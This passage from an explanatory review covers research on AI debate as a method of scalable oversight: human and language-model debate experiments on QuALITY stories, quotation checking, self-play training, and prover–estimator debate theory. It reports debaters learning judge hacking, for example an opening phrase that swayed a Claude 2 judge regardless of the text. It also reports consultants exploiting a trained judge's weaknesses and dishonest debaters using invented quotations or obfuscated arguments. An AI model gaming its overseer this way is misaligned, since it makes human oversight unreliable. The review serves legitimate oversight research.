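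The results are less encouraging for the plan to leave doubtful debates undecided. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Ignoring every less confident verdict would have raised accuracy by just 4 points. Bowman estimated that even after the judges had spent months practicing and discussing debates, they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Flawed questions account for part of this, but the judges had not learned to recognize an incomplete case.

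### Testing the old complaints about free text

The NYU team read every human debate in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the reasons. A debate could have several tags. The percentages are consistent with a total of 24 debates, so each debate accounts for about 4 percentage points. Some of the tags roughly match the complaints from OpenAI's free-text trials.

| Complaint from 2019 | Closest NYU tag | Share of wrong debates |
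|---|---|---|
| Debaters ignore each other's points | Lack of clash | 21% |
| Judges lose track of what has been answered | Judge misses a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| Debates fail to narrow | Debate is hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 4% |
| Debaters exploit shifting meanings | Question depends on slight differences in meaning | 8% |

Only one of the 24 wrong verdicts came from a debate that an attentive judge would have found hard to follow, although confusing debates had been one of the main reasons for adding structure. Inattention by judges was a much more common cause of wrong verdicts. Numbered objections should help most with inattention, since a list makes it harder to overlook an unanswered point.

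The NYU table lists lack of clash among the honest debater's errors. It has no separate tag for dishonest debaters who avoid questions, a problem OpenAI had complained about. The five or so debates tagged with lack of clash therefore suggest that honest debaters sometimes left a false argument unanswered, and a rule requiring a reply to every objection might have helped them.

If such rules had corrected every verdict tagged for inattention or lack of clash without causing new errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to between 90% and 94%, depending on how many debates had both tags. This is a generous upper limit, because an inattentive judge can also misread a numbered list, and the added rules create other difficulties.

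The most common problem, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Numbering the claims would not have brought that evidence into the debate. In another 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring an extra round in such cases, which would keep the free-text format.

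Judge skill mattered too. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and each judge in the better half was correct at least 90% of the time. Free text can evidently work very well on these questions with a careful judge, although some of these judges saw too few debates for their individual scores to be reliable.

The team tagged only the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, so the table does not show how common these problems were overall. Dishonest debaters may also have dodged questions in many debates that they lost. If so, evasion is less dangerous when the opponent can quote the source, but the published counts are not enough to establish this.

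### Why the result differed from the earlier NYU studies

Michael and colleagues gave several possible reasons why debate helped in their experiment but not in the two by Parrish and colleagues. The most convincing is that the judges in the newer experiment could not see the story. In the earlier single-turn study, judges who had 90 seconds with the text and saw no arguments from debaters were right about two thirds of the time, so they had less need of the debaters. Michael and colleagues say the judges in both earlier studies had 90 seconds, but those in the two-turn study had five minutes for each verdict, which made the information gap between judges and debaters even smaller.

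Questions from the judge probably helped too, though the pilots offer only informal support for this. The freelance writers of 2022 never learned what puzzled a particular judge. They also wrote their arguments and counter-arguments separately, sometimes weeks or months apart, and never had to defend an argument against live criticism.

The number of rounds is a weaker explanation. A second turn made no difference in the two-turn study, and the NYU debates averaged only 2.7 rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. Michael and colleagues argued, however, that when a debate can always continue, a debater has a reason to avoid any claim that the opponent could refute in the next round. Comparing two fixed lengths does not test this incentive,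 because in both cases the debaters know when the last turn will come.

The studies also used different baselines, which may explain their different results as much as any other factor. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with excerpts chosen by both sides, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a single expert who was wrong half the time. Debate could easily beat the second baseline without beating the first. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations from a debate, so their 84% does not show that the prose around the quotations helped.

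Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined and had revealed 5.8% of it on average by the end, compared with 3.5% in debates. The amount of quotation alone therefore does not explain the result. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had been unable to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. The benefit of debate may come largely from having two people with opposite interests choose the evidence, which is just as possible with numbered claims.

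### Obfuscated arguments and the missing comparison

Michael and colleagues had no significant trouble with obfuscated arguments. They noted that OpenAI's debates had used recursion, lacked quoted evidence and dealt with tricky questions meant to reveal the limits of debate.

The choice of questions is probably enough to explain the difference. The NYU debaters had read the whole story and could reread it at any time, whereas a physics debater has no such text to consult. If an opponent invented an event or left out an important one, the NYU debaters could usually find the relevant page.

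Michael and colleagues also acknowledged that stronger dishonest strategies might exist, and that their debaters might have failed to discover them or given up too soon. They doubted whether their results would extend to knowledge that comes from very many examples, such as an expert's intuition. No short quotation can establish that kind of knowledge, a difficulty Barnes had described in physics.

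The study therefore does not show that free text resists obfuscation better or produces more accurate verdicts than a structured format. OpenAI's physics debates and the NYU experiment differed in the questions, the evidence, the judge's role, the length of a turn and the kind of gap between debaters and judge. The NYU team did not run a structured version on the same stories, although debaters could have attached verified quotes to numbered claims and recursed on a disputed event in the plot.

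Adding a structured condition would also have meant a lot more work, because the debaters would have had to learn a second set of rules and the judges would have needed more stories they had not read. The team already needed nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results, and each judge could take only one question about any given story, because a second debate would have revealed more of the plot.

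Michael and colleagues nevertheless recommended free text for future experiments with AI debaters, with quotations mixed into the arguments and a judge who decides based on the whole transcript. The judge could still apply some of the older rules, for example by announcing that debaters must respond to every claim or that any exposed lie will count heavily against them. The researchers could then compare norms without building each one into the software, and they expected this to become much faster once language models could debate well enough to replace the human debaters.

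## Language-model debaters with checked quotations, 2023–2024

Language models debated in place of humans in four studies between autumn 2023 and September 2024. All four tested prose debates about QuALITY texts that the judge could not see, and used software to check the debaters' quotations. None used numbered claims or recursion. Developers have since replaced every model in these studies, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest. However, the teams varied several features of the format separately, which the studies with human debaters had rarely done.

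### One statement each from Claude 2

In Anthropic's earlier attempts at debates between models, the debaters did not engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan therefore reduced the debate to one statement per side. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 read the same text, and each argued for its assigned answer without seeing the other's statement, so it could rebut only the objections it expected. The judge, also based on Claude 2, saw the question, the two answers and the two statements, then picked an answer.

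Training rewarded the debaters only for persuading the judge. The judge gave each answer a probability, and a debater's reward was the logarithm of the odds on its own answer. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80%, the debater for A received ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4, and the debater for B received −1.4. One model argued both sides and learned from its wins and losses, a method called self-play. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a model of human preferences, but it proved unnecessary.

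The judge trained at the same time, learning to predict the correct answer from the two statements. Another judge trained on the same 1,586 questions without seeing any debate. The accuracies below are for 500 other questions.

| Training step | Judge with debate | Judge without debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

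Judges without a debate did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. General knowledge probably helped them, since some of the texts were magazine articles, including one on whether an American president could still hide an affair in 1996.

The increase from 73.1% to 77.7% seems to come from the judge's training rather than from better arguments. The debaters became more persuasive, but judges were not clearly more accurate when stronger debaters argued both sides. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were the likely reason.

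In early runs, before the judge was also trained, the debater also learned to begin its defense of a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might look correct at first glance, but that a closer look favored its own. This opening swayed the judge regardless of what the text said. This is a simple case of judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by means other than being right. The problem went away once the judge was trained on the correct answers.

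### What a quotation check can establish

Debaters put tags around each quotation, and the checking software searches the source for the same words. The version that Khan and colleagues used ignored punctuation and capitalization. It labeled a quotation as verified if it found an exact match and as unverified otherwise, even if the debater had made only a small copying error. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

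The software checks that quoted words appear in the source, but not that they mean what the debater claims. In one of Anthropic's sample debates, the question is where a character called Dan takes his companion Blote, who wants a time machine. The right answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a time machine factory. The debater arguing for the factory used two quotations that the software verified, one in which Dan finds a company called "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and another in which he points out a building to land on.

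The debater arguing for the prison quoted a passage in which the travelers pass through a barred door and Dan says, "This is where they do time." This is by far the best evidence in the debate, but the software marked it as unverified, so a judge who followed the instructions strictly would have had to ignore it.

A debater can also misapply a genuine quotation. In another sample debate, a debater used the same line about a character laughing as evidence of the character's reaction to two different events. The program cannot detect this, so the judge depends on the opponent to point it out, which the opponent has no chance to do in a one-statement debate.

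Khan and colleagues found that model judges, too, sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being instructed not to. More persuasive debaters relied less on invented quotations and used more and longer verified ones. In the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues replaced "quote" with "passage" in the instructions because debaters had taken "quote" to mean a character's speech and found nothing to extract from articles without characters.

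### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and several other organizations, published their study in February 2024. Their debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, after reading the arguments from earlier rounds. They could also plan in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge saw.

The team did not train its main debaters. It made them more persuasive with a method called best-of-N, usually with N set to 16:

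1. The debater, usually OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, writes 16 versions of its argument for the round.
2. Software checks the quotations in each version.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which has not seen the story, reads each version next to a stock reply that merely asserts the opposite answer.
4. The version that makes this copy most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate.

No step uses the correct answer, so the method could in principle work on questions whose answers nobody can check. It strengthens both sides, and the experiment tested whether the honest side would gain more.

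The team ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. It gave each debater an Elo rating, a chess measure in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and Claude 2.1 without selection had a rating of zero, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 69% of debates between them.

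Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and the difference was larger for more persuasive debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. One likely reason is that a long story contains more good evidence for what happened than for what did not, so a debater that searches harder for convincing material can find more of it when defending the correct answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the results of their pixel game.

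Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As consultants became more persuasive, they improved most at defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate.

| Judge | No debate | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy with no help and its accuracy with access to the whole story. Human judges scored 60% without a debate, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so their 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

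Debate's 22-point accuracy advantage over consultancy with a model judge is less impressive than it looks. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since its accuracy was 54%, it must have accepted about 94% of the consultant's correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Debate prevents this failure almost automatically, because a judge cannot agree with both debaters. Human judges were less gullible, and debate improved their accuracy by 10 points over consultancy.

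### Debates with and without the judge's questions

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges should be able to speak during a debate. The NYU pilots of 2022 had suggested that they should. Human judges either read a finished transcript (static debate) or could comment after a round (interactive debate), for example to ask for clarification or question one debater. Both formats used the same questions, judges and debater model, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of a format rule in the literature.

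Human judges were equally accurate in the static and interactive versions. The main test had 953 judgments, roughly 240 each for static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy. Samples of that size could have missed a true difference of up to about 6 points, and the margin is wider still because the judgments covered only 47 questions. Model judges were less accurate in interactive debates than in static ones.

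The team found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards points they doubt. The debates' fixed length may partly explain it. Every debate ran for three rounds, so judges could not stop too early and debaters had two chances to reply to each other without a judge's prompting. In the NYU pilots, debates without questions had often ended before the honest debater made a convincing case.

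Another likely reason is that the debaters often missed the best evidence. The team read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and found that the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of them. The corresponding figure for NYU's human debaters was 46%. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater left it out or repeated an earlier quotation instead. The judges had not read the story, so they did not know to ask for the missing passage.

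Other problems were less common. The correct debater failed to answer its opponent properly in 26% of the wrong debates, and 9% were hard to follow even for an attentive judge. Requiring debaters to answer every objection might have helped with the first problem, but it would have done little for the 67% unless the objections also pushed debaters to search the story again.

Human judges recognized uncertain cases better than those at NYU had. When Khan and colleagues discarded static-debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. This gives some support to Bowman's plan to leave doubtful debates undecided, at least for questions about stories. Model judges were overconfident. In a quarter of all cases, GPT-4-Turbo changed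 its verdict when the two answers swapped places and was still more than 98% confident.

### Mathematics, logic and images

Future AI systems will probably differ from their supervisors in more than what they have read, but Khan and colleagues found no benefit from the same kind of debate when there was no hidden text. GPT-4 was less accurate on nine of ten question sets when it argued both sides and judged the debate than when it answered the questions directly. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also did not improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2.

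Kenton and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in July 2024. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered school mathematics, formal logic, academic subjects, advanced science and common misconceptions. In the last set, debaters and judges saw the same images. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

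The debates kept the prose format and the default of three rounds. When there was no article, the instructions left out quotations. In mathematics, for instance, the judge chose between two short computer programs, only one of which gave the right answer to a word problem. In logic, the wrong answer was a copy of the correct chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped.

| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
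|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | More accurate | More accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
| No article | More accurate | More accurate with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), less accurate with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Images | More accurate | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On questions with a hidden article, every judge did better by reading the article than by judging a debate about it. On questions without one, Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate. The one statistically significant gain is weak evidence, because the team made many such comparisons and chance alone would occasionally produce a result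 at that level.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy is an easy baseline when the consultant is wrong half the time. They suggested that judge models might do better with practice, because developers train them to answer questions directly and seldom train them to weigh a debate. Adding six worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference, and asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either had no effect or made them worse. The team suspected that weak judges were following their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

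The team also read 24 debates in which its strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge did so because it made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information.

In these debates the honest debater knew where the mistake was, so the problem was not obfuscation. A recursive format might have helped by making the judge look only at the disputed step, but a judge that makes logical errors could misjudge that step too. Kenton and colleagues did not test recursion, though they mentioned cross-examination as a direction for future work.

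The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions. In 6 of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. The question-definer in OpenAI's 2020 rules was meant for this situation.

### Weak opponents and trained judges

Most language models of this period were trained to be honest and helpful, which made them poor at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded when the question was about academic knowledge or mathematics. A judge can then score highly without any skill, so high accuracy may not measure how well the format works. Concessions were less of a problem with questions about stories, because a long text usually contains some passages that make a wrong answer look plausible.

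In a project at NYU, people who could not program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) reports that the team stopped after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller had more success in August 2024 with a trained judge. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, GPT-3.5 judged academic questions more accurately with debates between copies of GPT-4o than without them. Debates made no such difference when GPT-4o was the judge. This fits the idea that a weaker judge needs practice with debates to benefit from them, but the team tested only one kind of question. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found gains on code and mathematics for all but the weakest combinations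 of debater and judge.

### Letting a debater choose its side

The 2018 proposal let debaters choose their own answers, but the studies described so far assigned them. Kenton and colleagues examined a version closer to the proposal, which they called open debate. One debater defends the answer it would give if asked the question directly, and its opponent defends the other answer. The team compared this with open consultancy, in which a single model defends the answer it prefers. For this test, the team selected existing debates in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice and ran no new ones.

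Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of those without an article and 71% of those with images. Judges agreed more readily with a consultant than with a debater who faced an opponent, which raised their accuracy when the model had chosen correctly and lowered it otherwise. On questions with hidden articles, open consultancy led to higher accuracy than debate. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with debate and consultancy, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

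However, judges were much better at rejecting the model's wrong choices in open debate. Kenton and colleagues argued that this matters more for training, because a judge who approves the model's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them. An opponent therefore seems useful mainly as protection against the model's errors, although it also makes judges somewhat more doubtful of correct answers. The two sides still could not agree with each other, although the 2018 game allows this.

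### Training debaters through self-play

Selecting the best of several arguments only approximates what training might do. In September 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of NYU reported training a debater in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model even then. It first learned to imitate transcripts from Michael and colleagues' human debates and Khan and colleagues' model debates, then practiced against itself on 1,252 questions about stories the judge could not see.

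Each debate had two turns, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each turn. During training, one debater wrote two versions of its opening speech. Each version started a separate branch of the debate, where that debater wrote two versions of its second speech, giving four complete debates from one question. At the end of each debate, the judge gave its confidence in that debater's answer, and the model learned to prefer the version of a speech that had led to higher confidence on average.

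The judge was GPT-4-Turbo with extra training on human verdicts. Without that training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The team did not train the judge on the new debaters' speeches, so any later gain in accuracy had to come from the debaters.

Training debaters with a reward that made no use of correct answers raised judge accuracy by a modest 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) on 433 test questions. Judges also did better with more skilled debaters on both easy and hard questions. Radhakrishnan had found no clear effect of this kind in 2023, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

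Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Their speeches also became more repetitive, and by the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters, by contrast, quoted 96% more words than before training.

Debaters who often won with the trained judge also often won with an untrained GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of win rates. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the trained judge's weaknesses. Having an opponent seems to make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit, perhaps because an empty claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

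### Two sides without an exchange

To separate the sources of debate's advantage, Arnesen, Rein and Michael also compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with two new versions of consultancy. In both new versions, the judge heard the case for each answer, but neither consultant saw what the other had written.

| Format | How the judge decides | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Hears one consultant, who is wrong half the time | 68% |
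| Ensembled consultancy | Assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the team averages the results | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | Reads speeches by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points. Hearing a case for each answer accounts for 4 of those points, and reading the two cases together accounts for another 3. The debaters' replies to each other account for at most the remaining 2.

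Even those 2 points may come from differences in training between the debaters and consultants. The team tested this with single-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, so the judge reads the same kind of material as in double consultancy. From about halfway through training, debaters still helped the judge slightly more than consultants did. This suggests that training against an opponent teaches a model to write more useful speeches, even if it never answers that opponent.

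The team's sample transcript helps explain why the replies had so little effect. The debaters disagree about why a family is traveling through space. One says they are missionaries, and the other says they want to make money. Each debater's second speech starts by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost the same sentence, so a judge who has not read the story learns little from the accusations.

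### Quotations or arguments

Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test of what helps a model judge by removing either the quotations or the arguments. In both debate and consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo judged best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. The researchers concluded that any prose helped the side with the wrong answer, because a debater can explain away a quotation or invent events around it. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because these made the debates easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

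In a survey after Khan and colleagues' fourth test with human judges, 13 of the 16 respondents said they relied mostly on quotations. More rounds of argument did not help model judges. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same over as many as six rounds, while GPT-3.5's fell sharply after the second. Kenton and colleagues thought this might mean that pointing out an opponent's errors has no advantage on QuALITY questions. In their own debates without quotations, judges did little or no better than when answering alone, although those questions also differed in other ways.

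Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2022, when excerpts helped human judges and written arguments added nothing. Those judges could search the story themselves. None of the later studies gave people only quotations from a story they could not see, so it remains uncertain whether people need the prose to make sense of the evidence, though they may need it more than a model does. In 14% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer depended on large inferences beyond the text, and quotations cannot supply those inferences without an explanation.

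Most of the gain in these studies probably came from verified quotations that two opposing sides chose. Explanations and replies contributed much less, at least with the models of 2023 and 2024. These results are weak support for free text as a format, since a judge could read the same quotations without any prose.

The reliance on checked quotations limits how far the results extend. Khan and colleagues expected debate to need some kind of checkable evidence in every field, such as experimental data in physics. They noted that a model may also know things from training that it cannot easily cite and that no tool can easily verify. A debater relying on such knowledge has to persuade the judge by argument, the part of the format that helped least in these experiments.

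## Recursive decomposition revised for debaters with limited computation, 2023–2026

Theorists kept explicit rules for debate while experimenters moved to prose. They wanted to prove that telling the truth is a debater's best strategy, and such a proof needs an exact list of each side's possible moves and the resulting rewards. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares this aim with cryptography, where engineers trust a protocol because researchers have proved what an attacker with limited computing power cannot do. It is hard to see how anyone could prove something similar about debaters who write whatever they like for a judge who goes by an overall impression. Experimenters mainly needed a format that people and language models could use without much practice.

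The proofs of 2018 and 2019 assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Obfuscated arguments work because real debaters don't, so later theorists looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computation can still win.

### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind proposed doubly-efficient debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. It is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

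In their example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. Debater A carries out the plan and records every step. For one study, A puts the chance that a human rater would see a clear flaw at 75%. Debater B, who checks each step, objects to this one and stops the debate. The researcher then asks human raters about that study alone. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, A wins the whole debate. Otherwise, B wins.

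The raters judge only one step, however long the review is, but they may have to judge it many times. The number of ratings depends on K, which measures how much small shifts in the raters' answers can change the final result. For K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings. A practical version could probably use far fewer, since proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, but the theorem guarantees only that the number does not grow with the length of the task.

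The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the plan, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This greatly improves on the 2018 proof, but it assumes that a person could check every step of the plan. A model may have learned a shortcut that takes a few steps, while the version that people could check might be as long as the model's entire training data, which is far too long for the honest debater to write out. The newer proof also assumes that debaters can accurately predict how people would answer any question that comes up along the way. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) works with the same kind of computation but uses a single AI system that proves its answer to the judge, with no opponent.

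Expanding only the disputed steps shortens the written argument, but this recursion brings back obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind theorists considered letting B test A with a trick question. B could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of A about the factors. B knows the answer, so it can expose A for claiming knowledge that A does not have. This works only if A cannot tell the trick question from a real one. The team found problems for which such questions are too hard to construct, and by 2025 it had a different solution.

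### Prover–estimator debate

In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
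3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. The process repeats until the subclaim is simple enough for a human judge to decide.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

reward = s × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and v is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. The number s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

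The earlier rounds use a similar reward to check whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. If the estimator assigned a claim a probability of 20% but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 60%, the prover can earn a reward for having marked 20% as too low. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator's opening probability favors the prover's answer.

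### How it handles a hidden flaw

In another version of the earlier example, the accounts have ten sections instead of 1,000 entries, and they again contain one error that neither side can locate. Both sides know the total is wrong, but the prover says the accounts are correct.

Under the new rules, the estimator gives the accounts a 0% chance of being correct. It says that exactly one of the ten sections is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so each has a 90% chance of being correct. The prover must pick a section and claim that 90% is too low or too high.

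| Section the prover picks | Chance | Reward for saying "too low" | Reward for saying "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Contains the error | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

The prover gains nothing on average from either choice, and it misses the small reward it would have received at the start for admitting that the accounts were wrong. Its average reward is therefore higher if it is honest, even though nobody has found the error.

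The estimator has to describe how the subclaims depend on one another. If the ten subclaims were independent, each with a 90% probability, there would be a 35% chance that all ten sections are correct. That would contradict the estimator's opening answer of 0%, and the prover could exploit the inconsistency.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that needs only somewhat more computation and whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The bound on this extra computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem is useful only when the prover splits claims into a few parts at a time.

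The proof also gives no usable way to find this estimator, because it builds one by repeatedly correcting the probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. A trained model would have to find a similar strategy by other means.

The two sides must also know roughly the same things. A reader commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the setting assumes both sides are the same model or similar models. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

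### The stability condition

The estimator can spread its doubt across sections, which makes an honest prover's task harder. Suppose the accounts are correct, and the prover knows that every section is too. The estimator can still insist that exactly one section is wrong and give each a 90% probability of being correct. It is then completely wrong about the accounts but only 10 percentage points off on each section, so the prover earns only 0.1 when the judge checks one.

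An argument is stable if the estimator cannot hide a large error about the conclusion in small errors about the parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim's estimated chance of having the wrong truth value is at most ε, then

chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

In the accounts example, ρ is 10, because ten separate doubts of 10% can add up to complete doubt about the total. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. ρ is 4 for a claim about what most published studies show, if two thirds of the studies support it. An estimator who denies the claim must be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, and the prover can pick that study.

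The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a prover who has told the truth throughout can recover earlier losses once the estimator or the judge gives the right answer.

When stability fails, the estimator can lose less by lying. Suppose the rules assume ρ = 4, but the prover has to defend correct accounts with ten sections of ten pages each, which takes two rounds of splitting. An estimator that admits the accounts are correct gives the prover the starting reward of 1/4³, or about 0.016. A stubborn estimator says that exactly one of the 100 pages is wrong, which gives each section a 90% probability of being correct and each page 99%. Because these probabilities are consistent, the prover earns nothing until the judge checks a page, and then it earns 0.01.

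The prover gives the right answer with justified confidence, but its argument receives less reward than it should. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as an error on the side of safety, because when stability fails, an estimator can still defeat false arguments but the prover may be unable to win with a true one. Raising ρ to 10 would fix the example, but the starting reward would fall to 0.001, as would the difference in reward between a prover that is always right and one that is always wrong. Training on such small differences takes many more debates.

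When an argument is stable, the protocol can save a lot of training. Under the older rules, if each of three rounds splits the argument into ten branches, an honest opponent who chooses branches at random reaches a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the protocol needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to produce a useful signal.

The definition of stability has changed since 2025. The first preprint defined it with conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is, given others), which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Li and colleagues have since studied the same condition as fractional block sensitivity, its name in the mathematics of yes-or-no functions.

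### How many arguments are stable

Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She pointed out that the condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. She also did not think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had published in 2020.

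Irving agreed with her overall assessment, and I think it is the right reading of the theorem. The theorem shows how to keep a dishonest prover from benefiting from dishonesty, but it does not establish how often an honest prover can make its case.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments always exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims. But someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent, and a judge may not be able to tell whether three studies share a hidden mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

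### Deep debates or large samples

In the discussion under the post, Irving also thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that too few people had therefore studied the problem in detail. Barnes again argued that experiments should have well-trained judges, deep debates and a very high standard of accuracy. Irving said he had recently made the same point about high standards to Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch for debate.

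Large samples of cheap debates make smaller differences between formats easier to detect, but nobody in the exchange defended using such samples. With 30 debates per format, a team has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 70% and 95%, and would usually miss a smaller one. The self-play study of 2024 could detect a gain of 4 points because it used 433 questions and a model as the judge.

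Whether to run many short debates or a few long ones depends on what the team wants to find out. Debaters have to discover and practice obfuscation, so hundreds of short debates between novices may never produce it. A few long debates can show that a format fails, as they did at OpenAI, but they cannot show which of two fairly good formats is better.

Irving also wanted question sets designed to provoke obfuscation. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to the debaters. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Because it is unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like, the question is a good test of how often stable arguments exist.

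### A first test with language models

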